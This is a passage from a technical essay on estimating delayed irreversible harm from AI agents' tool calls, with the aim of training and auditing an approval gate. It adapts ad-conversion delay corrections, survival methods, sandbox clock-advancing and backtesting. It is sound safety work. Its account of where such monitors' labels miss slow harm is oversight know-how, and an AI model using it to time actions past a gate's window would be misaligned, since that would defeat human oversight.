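| Yasui and colleagues' weights | 0.8335 | 0.4178 | 55% |
| Yasui and Kato's nnDF | 0.6859 | 0.5969 | Worse than uncorrected |
| Wang and colleagues' label correction | 0.8403 | 0.4104 | 84% |
| True labels | 0.8441 | 0.4025 | 100% |

This ranking isn't settled. Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, and attribute nnDF's collapse to its need to process all the data at once. In Yasui and Kato's test on the same log, with a simpler linear model, nnDF had the lowest log loss on three of seven days. Yasui and colleagues' weights did best on average in that test. However, they closed only about a fifth of the gap in log loss between training on uncorrected labels and training on true ones, compared with two thirds in Wang and colleagues' table.

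Yasui and Kato attribute the differences between days to new advertising campaigns, which had higher purchase rates than the old ones. In a simulation, training only on old cases worked best when new campaigns resembled earlier ones. When new campaigns differed a lot, Chapelle's model and the methods that corrected recent labels did better. A developer who often adds tools is in the second situation.

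Training speed may matter too. Yasui and colleagues needed about 140 hours to train Chapelle's model on seven data sets and 2.1 hours to train their own. They then ran a two-week live test on about a million advertisements. The corrected model's predictions were no longer too low, so it bid higher, which led to 31% more purchases and 28% more spending. The cost per purchase didn't change significantly. Similarly, a corrected approval gate would interrupt people more often.

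They ran that test only on a campaign that counted purchases for a week after the click. In offline tests, two campaigns with one-day and three-day limits had shown no significant gain. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), which uses these weights as a benchmark, also notes that the correction helps only where a meaningful share of early labels is wrong. Overwrites with a 24-hour window do not need this correction.

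Research on delayed purchases continues. *TWICE* (2026) uses two clocks and two time windows to predict purchases far ahead. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much people spend instead of whether they buy, which could be a starting point for predicting how large a harm is. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses successive delays, a pattern that also occurs when damage appears and somebody repairs it later. In *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a model trained on short-window Criteo labels scored about two AUC points lower than one trained on final labels, and inverse-probability weights closed part of that gap.

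These numbers probably overstate how well the methods would work on reversibility labels. About half of Criteo purchases arrive within a day according to Yasui and colleagues, and 61% according to Chen and colleagues. For the hypothetical retention changes, the share is only 3.3%, so far fewer of the true outcomes are visible when correction begins.

### Turning the results into training targets for a language model

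A language model can serve as the gate. The developer describes a tool call to the model, asks whether irreversible harm will follow within 30 days, and reads the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next word. Fine-tuning normally uses one right answer per example, but an incomplete record doesn't have one.

One solution is a soft target, which splits the credit between "yes" and "no". These are the targets for retention changes at H = 30 days, if the corrector is accurate:

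| Record | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Harm on day 12 | 100% |
| Quiet after 1 day | 6.0% |
| Quiet after 7 days | 4.3% |
| Quiet after 20 days | 1.5% |
| Quiet after 30 days or longer | 0% |

The penalty comes from Wang and colleagues, with w as the target and q as the probability of "yes". If the training software accepts only whole answers, the developer can include a quiet run twice, once with "yes" at weight w and once with "no" at weight 1 − w. Teaching the model to write "6%" as text is a weaker option, because the usual penalty treats "7%" and "60%" as equally wrong.

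The corrector requires the age of each record, but the language model's prompt must not include it. Every action has an age of zero when the gate evaluates it. If the prompt included dates or ages, the model could learn that recent actions are safe, which is the bias the developer wants to remove.

The model can predict harm separately for each period instead of using a single target: on day 1, on days 2 to 7 if there was none on day 1, and on days 8 to 30 if there was none in the first week. The developer applies the penalty only to predictions whose outcomes are in the record. Multiplying the probabilities of no harm in each period up to day 1, 7 or 30, then subtracting the product from one, gives the probability of harm by that day. Predicting harm by each horizon directly is simpler, but the model could then give harm within 30 days a lower probability than harm within seven. Predicting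 by period rules that out and lets different users apply the same model to different horizons.

The last option is to mask the unknown cases, which means giving them no penalty. This requires the inverse-probability weights but no corrector. Without the weights, the model learns the 18.2% figure for overwrites.

### Two precedents with language models

At least two studies have combined language models with methods for censored data, though neither concerns reversibility. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies how many times a language model can respond to the same prompt before it writes something unsafe, such as toxic text. If nothing unsafe has appeared when the budget for that prompt runs out, the count is right-censored. The method predicts a number of responses for each prompt and aims for at least 90%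 of new prompts to produce nothing unsafe before reaching that number.

The method first trains a model on prompts with up to 500 responses each. To calibrate the model's predictions, it uses a weighted coin toss to choose which prompts from a fresh set to test. It samples each chosen prompt up to its predicted limit and weights the result by 1 divided by that prompt's chance of being chosen. It then adjusts the predictions until the weighted share of early failures is at most 10%.

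Davidov and colleagues know the weights exactly because they set the odds of the coin toss. A sandbox tester could also know them exactly if they follow the same rule, that the time allotted to an action may depend only on what is known about it before the test. Davidov and colleagues also show that large weights loosen their guarantee and make the estimates more variable, so they cap the predicted limits to keep the weights small.

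The method was tested on 99,442 prompts with a small Llama model, and another model judged toxicity. It stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. A simpler scheme, which assigned budgets at random regardless of the prompt, missed the target when budgets were small.

The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, not for any chosen group, so a developer couldn't rely on it for retention changes alone. A 90% bound would also be uninformative for these changes, because 90% of them never cause harm. A 99% bound would be about 3.2 days, the time by which 1% of them have caused harm.

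Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on patient records. They avoided censored labels by asking which of two patients would have the event first. Suppose patient A has a fracture in year 5, B has one in year 10, and C leaves the study in year 8 without one. A comes before both B and C, but the order of B and C is unknown because C might have had a fracture in year 9. Training on yes/no labels for year 9 would exclude C altogether.

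The model compares a new patient with 50 patients from the training data, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model expects the new patient to have the event first. Wei and colleagues measured the share of comparable pairs that each method ordered correctly. For deaths among 9,928 intensive-care patients, it was 77.6% with Llama, 78.4% with Qwen and 75.3% with the Cox model, a standard survival regression. For fractures the lead was smaller, at 74.2% with Llama against 73.7%. The margins of error overlapped on both tasks.

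When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model with a logistic regression on the same pairs, the results were clearly worse for intensive care and slightly worse for fractures.

The score ranks patients without giving a probability, so it would be hard to use at a gate with a 2% threshold. Ranking also doesn't remove the effect of a short window. If a tester watches overwrites and retention changes for one day, the overwrite is the harmful one in about 97% of the comparable pairs with one of each. With complete follow-up the figure is 53%, and it is above 50% only because overwrites do their harm sooner.

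### Choosing a method

For new sandbox tests, the period-by-period hazard method is the best starting point. It does not assume a formula for the delays, uses every run for as long as it was observed, and gives the probability of harm at several horizons. The other methods suit existing records or tests in which the tester can control how long each run is observed.

| What the developer has | Method | What it assumes | How it fails |
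|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with different lengths, some reaching H | Period-by-period hazards | Runs that stop early have the same prospects as similar runs that continue | Outputs unsupported numbers for periods nobody watched |
| A random share of runs watched until H | Inverse-probability weights | The chance of being watched is known and above zero | A few runs carry huge weights |
| Long follow-up and a steady stream of late harm | Chapelle's model | Delays are exponential | Misses harm that arrives on a schedule, and may not converge |
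| Months of logs and little change in the tools | Label correction | Old actions predict how recent ones turn out | Misses harm that is slower than the gap between the two dates |
| Many old actions and no new tools | Training only on actions at least as old as H | Old and new actions carry the same risk | Learns nothing about recent tools |
| No run that reaches H | None of these | | Extend some runs, or shorten the period that "safe" covers |

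## Choosing how long to watch

A tester who has estimated π and F(t) for a type of action can calculate how long to watch it. They first set ε, the largest share of false "safe" labels they will accept, then find the shortest observation window W that keeps the share at or below ε.

### From an acceptable error to a window

The share of "safe" labels that are false is π(1 − F(W)) / (1 − πF(W)). Requiring this to be at most ε and rearranging gives

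F(W) ≥ (π − ε) / (π(1 − ε))

With π = 10% and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.09/0.099, or 90.9%, so the window has to be long enough for at least that share of the eventual harm to appear. That takes 4.8 hours for the file overwrites in the earlier example and 72 days for the retention changes.

If π is no larger than ε, the tester can meet the target without watching at all. For example, if 1% of actions of some type cause irreversible harm, a tester who labels them all "safe" still meets a 1% target. A developer who worries about rare but severe harms should therefore set a much lower ε for the actions that could cause them.

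For exponential latencies with mean m, the window has a simple form. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and

W = m × ln(odds of π / odds of ε)

| Acceptable share of false "safe" labels, ε | Harm that must have appeared, F(W) | Window for overwrites | Window for retention changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% | 1.5 hours | 22 days |
| 1% | 90.9% | 4.8 hours | 72 days |
| 0.1% | 99.1% | 9.4 hours | 141 days |

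An error in the mean latency matters more than an error in π. Doubling π for retention changes from 10% to 20% would raise the watch time needed for the 1% target from 72 days to 96. Doubling the mean latency from 30 days to 60 would raise it from 72 days to 144.

The window can be much shorter if "safe" only has to hold until a target horizon H. The condition becomes F(W) ≥ (πF(H) − ε) / (π(1 − ε)), which requires a window of only 23 days for retention changes when H = 30 days. Limiting the period the label covers may take less effort than any improvement in testing.

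A single window for all actions is a poor choice. Watching all 10,000 actions for 72 days would take about 719,000 sandbox-days (a sandbox-day is one sandbox running for one day), while separate windows would take 361,000. A common window of 51 days would also bring the average error to 1%, but about 2% of the "safe" labels on retention changes would be false, compared with almost none of those on overwrites. The tester would use 256,000 sandbox-days on overwrites, which need only 1,000.

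### Why the slowest harms set the window

Two types of action can have the same median latency but need very different windows. In both columns of the table, half of the eventual harm appears within a day, and π is 10%.

| | Exponential | Log-normal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median latency | 1 day | 1 day |
| Harm visible after 7 days | 99.2% | 83.5% |
| Time by which 95% has appeared | 4.3 days | 27 days |
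| Window for ε = 1% | 3.5 days | 14 days |
| Window for ε = 0.1% | 6.8 days | 113 days |

Tightening the target share of false "safe" labels from 1% to 0.1% doubles the window under the exponential form and multiplies it by eight under the log-normal. A tester who assumed the exponential form when the log-normal was true would choose 6.8 days for the 0.1% target, but the actual share would be 1.8%.

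Advertising data suggest that such tails are common in practice. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that purchase delays have long tails, differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard formula. They split each label into parts by length of delay, and train on each part using only clicks old enough for that part to be complete. A developer could do the same with harm, using last week's actions to learn about harm in the first day, but only actions at least three months old to learn about harm in the third month. The developer would then not need to choose one window for the whole training set.

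When harm depends on a scheduled event, such as a backup expiring, the tester should base the window on that date instead of a percentile, and add enough time for somebody to need the backup.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a tester has 139 sandboxes for 72 days, or about 10,000 sandbox-days. The tester could run about 10,000 one-day tests of retention changes and observe about 33 harms, or run 139 tests of 72 days each and observe about 13.

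The short runs reveal more harm, and in some kinds of testing they would be the better choice. A paper on equipment testing in the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) assumes that lifetimes are exponentially distributed. The machines' total running time until failure then contains all the information in the data about the mean lifetime, so it makes little difference whether the hours come from many machines or a few.

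Retention changes don't meet the assumption of a constant hazard, because 90% of them never cause harm. As the harmful ones drop out, the hazard among the rest falls. The 33 early harms contain no information about that fall. A tester who took the first day's hazard of 0.33% per day as permanent would predict harm in 21% of changes by day 72, when the true figure is 9.1%.

The 139 long runs do cover the full 72 days, but their estimate of harm within that time is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14%. They also include only 139 different actions, which is very few for training a model to distinguish one action from another.

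Combining the two plans works better, especially when the tester doesn't yet know which actions are slow. Suppose half of the actions are overwrites and half are retention changes. The tester could run 5,000 actions for one day, then continue 70 randomly chosen quiet runs to day 72. The table compares this with the two simpler plans for the same total running time. The margins are standard errors in percentage points.

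| Plan | Estimated harm from overwrites | Estimated harm from retention changes within 72 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs of one day | 10% ± 0.4 | Unknown |
| 139 runs of 72 days | 10% ± 3.6 | 9.1% ± 3.4 |
| 5,000 runs of one day, 70 of them continued | 10% ± 0.6 | 9.1% ± 4.6 |

The combined plan is six times as precise as the plan with only long runs for overwrites, and only a third less precise for retention changes. About half of its long runs go to overwrites, where watching past the first day adds no information. A tester who sees this can use the next round of long runs mostly for retention changes. If all 70 long runs had been for retention changes, the standard error would have been 3.4 points, the same as in the plan with only long runs.

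Medical researchers call this two-phase sampling. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022) traces it back at least to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1938. Researchers collect readily available information on everybody, such as routine health records, and carefully audit a subsample. In the sandbox, the first day provides the readily available information and the next 71 days are the audit.

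The first phase can guide the choice of subsample. In simulations for *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021), the best designs oversampled the less common groups, especially when the first-phase data were often wrong. A tester rarely knows the error rates in advance. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020) handles this by auditing a pilot sample first, then using it to estimate the unknown quantities and allocate the remaining audits.

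A standard rule for estimating the overall rate of late harm is to allocate long runs to each action type in proportion to the number of actions of that type times the standard deviation of their late outcomes. If two types are equally common, and 9% of the quiet runs of one later cause harm compared with 1% of the other's, the first should get about three times as many long runs.

However, the tester should not cut any type's share to zero. *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (2025) notes that methods based on a full statistical model allow some cases to have no chance of an audit, which makes them more flexible than inverse-probability weighting. With agents, leaving out a type of action is risky because no audit would then test the model's assumption that the action is always fast.

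### Collecting labels before a deadline

Developers are often limited by a deadline rather than a sandbox budget. Suppose a developer logs 20 retention changes a day for 90 days and must train a model at the end. If they require 72 days of follow-up, they can use only the actions from the first 18 days. The table shows how well the observed harm rate estimates the true π of 10% for different follow-up windows, with errors in percentage points.

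| Window | Actions old enough | Harm missed | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,780 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 66 days | 480 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 80 days | 200 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 85 days | 100 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. It is lowest at about 66 days. With only two changes a day, chance matters more and the best window falls to 48 days.

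Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher, proves a general version of this result in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, a preprint from October 2026. In the theorem, the developer collects examples for a period T, and waiting W for each label leaves a share 1 − W/T of the n examples. A label read after that wait is wrong with probability ν₀e^(−βW). The excess error, meaning how much worse the trained model does than the best model of its kind, is at most

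C₁ν₀²e^(−2βW) + C₂d / (n(1 − W/T))

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is. Waiting longer shrinks the first term because the labels improve, and increases the second because fewer examples remain. If there are enough early labels, and they are bad enough and improve fast enough, the total is lowest at a wait between zero and T. In Gaikwad's simulation, excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6 time units, then rose again with longer waits.

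This trade-off applies to anyone who trains on yes/no labels and discards actions that are too recent. The period-by-period hazard method largely avoids it.

Another drawback of waiting is that the system may change in the meantime. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay before a label arrives by the time the system takes to change. At a ratio of 0.25, the label arrives before the new behaviour has replaced the old. At 1, the labels reflect a mixture of the two, and at 2, the old behaviour has gone. If a provider moves its customers to a new backup system over 36 days, a 72-day window has a ratio of 2, and the labels describe a system the customers no longer use.

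*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) quantifies this drawback by adding an allowance for age to the upper limit on the error rate. The allowance equals the largest plausible change in risk per day times the average age of the labels in days. If each label takes d days to arrive and the developer pools k days of labels, their average age is d + (k − 1)/2. With a 72-day delay and 31 days pooled, the average age is 87 days.

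Suppose 300 such runs showed no harm, which puts an upper limit of 1% on the risk. If the risk could drift by 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance for drift is 0.87 points and the limit rises to 1.87%. Fraud analysts using this method must also decide how many days to pool, and they must do so before they see the errors. If they try several pooling periods and keep the one that looks best, the limit will be too low unless they correct for the number they tried.

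### How much a quiet run reveals

Most of *Delay Complexity Dimension* concerns how many examples a developer needs when labels arrive late or never. The simplest answer is to count only the labels that arrive. If half the labels arrive, the developer needs about twice as many examples.

But the absence of a label can also be informative. Gaikwad measures the uncertainty about an outcome by its entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when both outcomes are equally likely. The effective coverage, η, is the share of that uncertainty which the observations remove. If q is the share of labels that arrive within the window, then, when q is the same for all cases,

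η = q + (1 − q) × (uncertainty removed when no label arrives) / (original uncertainty)

If delay is unrelated to the outcome, η equals q. If the absence of a label fully determines the outcome, η is 100% however few labels arrive. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, the absence of a label can also be misleading, and η then drops below q. Gaikwad shows that, in the hardest cases, the number of examples any method needs grows in proportion to the Delay Complexity Dimension, d/η.

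In a simulation, half of the labels arrived in every condition, but a missing label was more informative in some conditions than in others. The condition where it was least informative needed 1.87 times as many examples as the condition where it was most informative. The theory predicted a factor of 1.73, while counting only the labels that arrived predicted no difference.

The same measure can compare purchases with the hypothetical retention changes. For purchases, Gaikwad used about 16 million clicks from the Criteo log.

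| | Window | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteo purchases | 12 hours | 45% |
| Criteo purchases | 30 days | 98% |
| Retention changes | 1 day | 2.3% |
| Retention changes | 30 days | 52% |
| Retention changes | 72 days | 84% |

A one-day test of a retention change therefore reveals very little. On the Criteo data, the disadvantage of training on short-window labels disappeared by 30 days. Longer windows never made the results worse, but the log already contained every final label, so waiting did not reduce the number of examples.

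Gaikwad also compared five ways of training on incomplete labels. On average, positive labels took six times as long to arrive as negative ones, so 45% of the positive labels and 97% of the negative ones arrived within the window. Three methods still had an excess error of about 0.025 after 6,400 examples: discarding the cases without labels, counting them as negative, and a simplified version of an advertising method called GDFM. Excess error went to zero with inverse-probability weights and with pseudo-labels, which replace a missing label with its estimated probability. Pseudo-labels did better at every sample size because they also use the cases without labels.

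That advantage depends on knowing the true delay distribution, which the experiment's pseudo-labels used but a tester would have to estimate. Any error in the estimate adds to the model's error, and Gaikwad leaves open when such an estimate can be reliable. Recording the exact delay instead of a yes/no answer helps in theory, but the developer then has to estimate more probabilities from the same data.

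The bigger difficulty for reversibility labels is that the main model assumes both positive and negative labels arrive. In a sandbox, "no harm yet" is not a negative label. The tester can confirm that an action is harmless until H only when H arrives, so negative labels always come last, and discarding unfinished runs leaves too many positives. Discarding unlabelled cases had the opposite effect in the simulation, where negative labels mostly came first.

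The theory is also incomplete and comes from a single-author preprint. Its upper and lower limits on the number of examples match only when η is at most 2.5 times q. The most interesting cases, where few labels arrive but the absence of a label is highly informative, remain open.

### Which runs to extend

A tester who can extend only some runs could choose them at random. Gaikwad calculates that following up B random cases adds B to the effective sample size, which is otherwise about nq.

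He also proposes a rule for choosing cases. The developer trains several plausible models on the labels so far and scores each case by

(share of models predicting harm) × (share predicting none) × (chance that no label arrives within the window)

The first two factors are largest when the models disagree, and the last is largest when waiting is unlikely to provide the missing label. The developer follows up the highest-scoring cases. Gaikwad proves that, for a batch chosen in advance, the rule is on average at least 63% as effective at eliminating wrong models as the best possible choice. In simulations with the chance of a missing label estimated from data, the rule did better at every budget than choosing at random, by disagreement alone or by delay alone. It beat random choice by 21 to 48 standard errors.

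The rule would waste money if applied unchanged to a sandbox. Suppose the models are split 50/50 on a quiet overwrite and 70/30 on a quiet retention change. After one day, a tester has no final label for about 90% of overwrites and 99.7% of retention changes. The scores are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.225 for the overwrite and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.997 = 0.209 for the retention change. The tester would keep watching the overwrite because it scores higher, although almost none of its harm comes after the first day.

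A better last factor would be the chance that a run with no observed harm so far will still cause harm. That chance is nearly zero for the overwrite and 9.7% for the retention change, so the retention change ranks much higher. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

Choosing cases by score also makes the sample unrepresentative, and Gaikwad has not yet proved how accurate a model trained on it will be. The tester should therefore reserve part of the budget for following up randomly chosen cases, and estimate harm rates either from those cases alone or with suitable weights.

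Gaikwad also tested whether combining labellers of different speeds helps. Giving all 160 cases to the fastest labeller produced 138 usable labels, while spreading them over ten labellers produced 84 and led to a worse model. The labellers differed only in speed, so the experiment isn't evidence against using several detectors that find different kinds of harm.

### Run times in malware testing

Security companies run suspicious programs in sandboxes to see what the programs do. For years they have had to decide how long to watch each one, since every extra minute reduces the number they can examine. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, found that researchers had used run times from 30 seconds to an hour, usually without explaining why. They also sent a test program to security services, and all 32 sandboxes that ran it stopped within four minutes.

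They then ran about 100,000 programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Most either finished within two minutes or ran for more than ten. They measured new behaviour by recording when each block of a program's code first ran.

| Time | Share of the code seen in 15 minutes that had already run |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 2 minutes | 98% |
| 3 minutes | 99% |

Even among programs that were still running at 15 minutes, more than 90% of this code had run within the first minute. The number of requests to the operating system kept rising steadily, but the programs were mostly repeating themselves.

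Küchler and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise malware from its behaviour. For programs that ran for at least five minutes, its AUC was 0.968 with one minute of data, 0.967 with two and 0.966 with ten. They recommend two minutes for classification, adjusted for the sandbox's speed.

A newer study comes to a similar conclusion, with a slightly longer time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The rhythm of execution*, estimate that the chance of learning something new about a program is 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. Higher Education Press' *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026) gives 5.6% after ten minutes, based on 111,747 samples, and recommends running programs for three to five minutes. Extending the run from three minutes to ten reduces the chance by only about two fifths, so the right stopping point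 depends on how much harm a late discovery would cause.

The two-minute plateau is a poor guide for reversibility labels because it measures when code runs, and damage can appear later. For example, an agent's request to shorten a retention period finishes in a moment, but a separate program deletes the backup weeks later. A test that stopped when the request's code finished running would miss the deletion. Recognising malware is also easier than observing its full consequences, since a program's first actions may identify it as malware.

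The percentages also depend on the 15-minute limit. The total includes only code that ran within that limit, not code that would have run on the second day, so the curve reaches 100% at 15 minutes by definition. The answer also changes with the event being counted. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that ran malware for up to an hour and counted the network addresses it contacted. Only 23.6% of those addresses had appeared in the first five minutes.

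Malware testers have also tried deciding during each run when to stop it. *MAXS* ended runs when more time seemed unlikely to be worthwhile, which cut the average run time by up to 50% with less than 0.3% loss of information. Testers of agent actions could do the same, but this would be informative censoring, so they would have to record the stopping rule and continue a random share of the runs it would have ended.

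### Moving the clock forward

A tester can shorten a long wait by moving the sandbox's clock forward. Küchler and colleagues did this on a small scale because some malware pauses to outlast the test. Whenever a program tried to pause, their sandbox added the length of the pause to its clock and let the program continue at once.

About 14% of the malicious programs requested a sleep delay, three quarters of them for less than a minute in total. Only 2.3% of the malicious programs slept for more than ten minutes. When the researchers restored the delays in their analysis, code coverage hardly changed and the number of operating-system requests in 15 minutes fell by 10%.

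Skipping sleep doesn't help when a program is waiting for something other than time. Of the malicious programs that ran for the full 15 minutes, at least 19.75% used a graphical interface to get user input. Another 11.19% kept waiting for internal signals, and 2.29% spent most of their time waiting for a remote server. Harm from an agent's action can also depend on people and outside systems.

| Possible harm | Does moving the sandbox's clock trigger it? |
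|---|---|
| A scheduled job deletes an old backup | Yes, if the job uses that clock |
| A password or licence expires | Yes, if the software checks that clock |
| The monthly billing run uses wrong figures | Yes, if the sandbox has realistic accounts |
| Log files fill a disk | Only if something is producing logs |
| A colleague needs a deleted document | No, unless a script plays the colleague |
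| An outside company deletes its copy | No, because it keeps its own time |

For retention changes, a tester can move the clock to day 31 and see within minutes whether the backup has expired. This measures the undo period, U, but not the time when damage appears, D, which depends on when somebody needs the old version. Suppose the backup expires in all 5,000 runs, but somebody would eventually need the old version in only 500. The tester would label all 5,000 changes "unsafe" by counting every expiry as harm, or all of them "safe" by waiting for complaints in an empty sandbox. The tester needs separate evidence of how often people ask for old versions, such as a company's records of restore requests.

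Moving the clock a day at a time is safer than jumping a month. After a jump, a scheduler may run a daily job once or skip it, so damage that builds up over 30 runs would never appear. At each step, the tester should let the scheduled jobs finish, run the checks, and record both the simulated and real time. The false date will cause some failures itself, such as when an outside service rejects a connection because the computer's clock is wrong, and the tester must not attribute these to the action.

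If each simulated day takes ten minutes, a 72-day test takes 12 hours, and 10,000 sandbox-days are enough for 20,000 such tests instead of 139. No published work seems to have tested this method on agents' actions, so a tester should also run a random subset in real time, ideally where people are using the system normally. If those runs show more harm by day 72 than the accelerated ones, the difference estimates the harm that moving the clock cannot trigger.

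## Checking the corrected labels and finding errors that waiting cannot fix

Every correction described so far estimates harm that nobody has seen yet, so an auditor needs to check whether the estimates are accurate. The auditor can do this with old actions, whose outcomes are already known, using a method forecasters call backtesting. The auditor hides the later part of each record, applies the correction to the rest, and compares the result with what happened.

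### Cutting old records short

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose actions at random, before anyone knows how they turn out. Watch all of them for a long time, such as 90 days, and keep them out of training.
2. Cut each record at a shorter window, such as 30 days. A harm on day 12 stays in the record, but an action that caused harm on day 50 becomes "quiet at 30 days".
3. Apply the correction to the shortened records.
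4. Compare its predictions for day 90 with the outcomes.

The choice has to be random because testers tend to keep watching the actions that worry them, which would make the test set riskier than the actions the approval gate will handle.

Suppose the test set contains 500 of the hypothetical retention changes, with π at 10% and a mean latency of 30 days. About 47 cause harm by day 90. The simplest correction multiplies the number of harms seen so far by F(90 days)/F(W). With the right F, the estimate is correct on average at any cut, but its accuracy in a single test varies a lot. The last column gives the standard error of the gap between estimate and outcome.

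| Records cut at | Average number of harms seen | Multiplier | Gap due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6 | 29 | 36 harms |
| 7 days | 10.4 | 4.6 | 13 harms |
| 30 days | 31.6 | 1.5 | 5 harms |

The 30-day cut is a useful test. Suppose a tester mistook 12.5 days, the average latency of the harms seen in the first 30 days, for the true mean. Their multiplier would be 1.1, so they would expect about 3 more harms after day 30. About 16 arrive, far too many to blame on chance.

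The one-day cut can't support or refute the correction. Harms come in whole numbers, so the estimate is 0 if the auditor sees none, 29 for one harm and 58 for two. Even the right multiplier can't produce an estimate close to 47, and the auditor sees no harms in 19% of such tests. The auditor would need about 28,000 actions cut at one day to match the relative precision of 500 actions cut at 30 days.

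The correction must use only what the developer could have known at the cut. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) gives a strict version of this rule for forecasts of figures that change after publication. A final label can enter the training data only if its full waiting period had passed by the cut-off date, and the inputs must have the values they had at the time. For example, if the model's inputs include the number of complaints about a tool, the auditor has to use the number on the day of the action. Adding new dated lines to a record instead of overwriting old ones keeps these earlier values available.

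*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* ran a similar test on classifiers that predict software bugs. It evaluated them on the same releases twice, with the labels available at the time and with labels from much later. The classifier that scored best on the early labels was also best on the later ones in only 49 of 108 comparisons, across 18 projects and six performance measures. The early labels also made precision look much worse than it was, because a correct warning about a bug that nobody had found yet counted as a false alarm.

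Even late labels can be incomplete. Falessi and colleagues cite their earlier finding that more than 25% of defective classes remained unidentified when they ignored the newest half of the releases. In the example, about 5% of the eventual harm comes after day 90. The backtest therefore checks predictions for day 90, and labeling an action "permanently safe" still requires an assumption about later harm.

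### Calibration at each horizon

A model is calibrated at a given horizon if its predicted risks match how often harm has occurred by then. *Machine Learning Support for Decision-Making in Kidney Transplantation* gives the example of a patient with a predicted 70% chance of surviving to some date. Among 100 identical patients, about 70 should survive that long. Since no two patients are identical, the usual method groups them by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with its outcomes. An auditor can do the same with tool calls, using Kaplan–Meier to estimate outcomes for groups with incomplete records.

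Checking the corrected labels at one horizon is not enough. The model in the last column below uses the mistaken mean latency of 12.5 days from earlier, with π chosen to fit the harm at 30 days.

| Horizon | True share of harmful retention changes | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 7 days | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 30 days | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 90 days | 9.5% | 6.9% |

An auditor who checked only day 30 would pass this model. The auditor should also check each type of tool separately. By day 30, 10% of overwrites and 6.3% of retention changes have caused harm, so a model that gave every action an 8.2% risk would look calibrated on an equal mix of the two.

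*Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, a study of survival with brain tumours, summarises calibration with the integrated calibration index, the average absolute difference between the predicted risks and a smoothed curve of observed risks. The study also reports the 90th percentile of those differences, which would help with agents if the largest errors fall on a few tools. For another measure, it leaves horizons beyond 60 months blank because too few patients remained under observation and the weights became unstable. An auditor should likewise leave a horizon blank if hardly any runs reached it.

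The auditor must not fill in missing outcomes with predictions from the model under test. D-calibration, a standard test, does something close to this by spreading each unfinished record over later outcomes in the proportions the model implies. *A-calibration* (Simonsen and Waagepetersen, 2025) points out that this can make a bad model look good. Its alternative test adjusts the expected number of events, and it detected faulty models at least as often as D-calibration in simulations with censoring rates of up to 50%. About 94% of retention changes are still censored after 30 days because no harm has appeared, so neither test has been shown to work at the rates an auditor would face.

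### Scoring incomplete records

The Brier score measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities in a single number. Let r be the predicted probability of harm by H. An action that causes harm by then scores (1 − r)², one that doesn't scores r², and the Brier score is the average. Lower is better. When some runs end early, the auditor weights the known outcomes as in inverse-probability training:

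- Harm by H: (1 − r)² / G(time of harm)
- Quiet at H: r² / G(H)
- Quiet when observation ended before H: 0

G(t) is the chance that the tester would still have been watching at time t. The average is still over all the runs.

In the training example, the tester watched a random half of the 5,000 retention changes for one day and the other half for 30 days. The table gives the scores at H = 30 days for three models, each of which assigns the same risk to every run.

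| Predicted risk | Brier score with unfinished runs counted as safe | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 0.0330 | 0.0628 |
| 3.3% | 0.0321 | 0.0601 |
| 6.3% (true risk) | 0.0330 | 0.0592 |

Without weights, a prediction of 3.3%, the harm rate in the uncorrected labels, scores best, and predicting the true risk scores the same as predicting one-nineteenth of that risk. With weights, predicting the true risk scores best. The differences in score are small because harm is rare. A score of 0.06 means little by itself, so the auditor should compare it with the score of a model that predicts the average risk for every action.

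### When the cut-off was fixed in advance

These weights work because the tester picked the long runs at random. In a log, the cut-off usually depends on the date of the action, and the model may be able to infer the date from its inputs.

Suppose a developer added a tool seven days before the log ends and the agent immediately made 500 retention changes with it. About 10 of them have caused harm, so their status at day 30 is known. The other 490 or so are unfinished and are excluded from the score. Every scored action from this tool is therefore harmful, and predicting a 100% risk of harm gets the best score.

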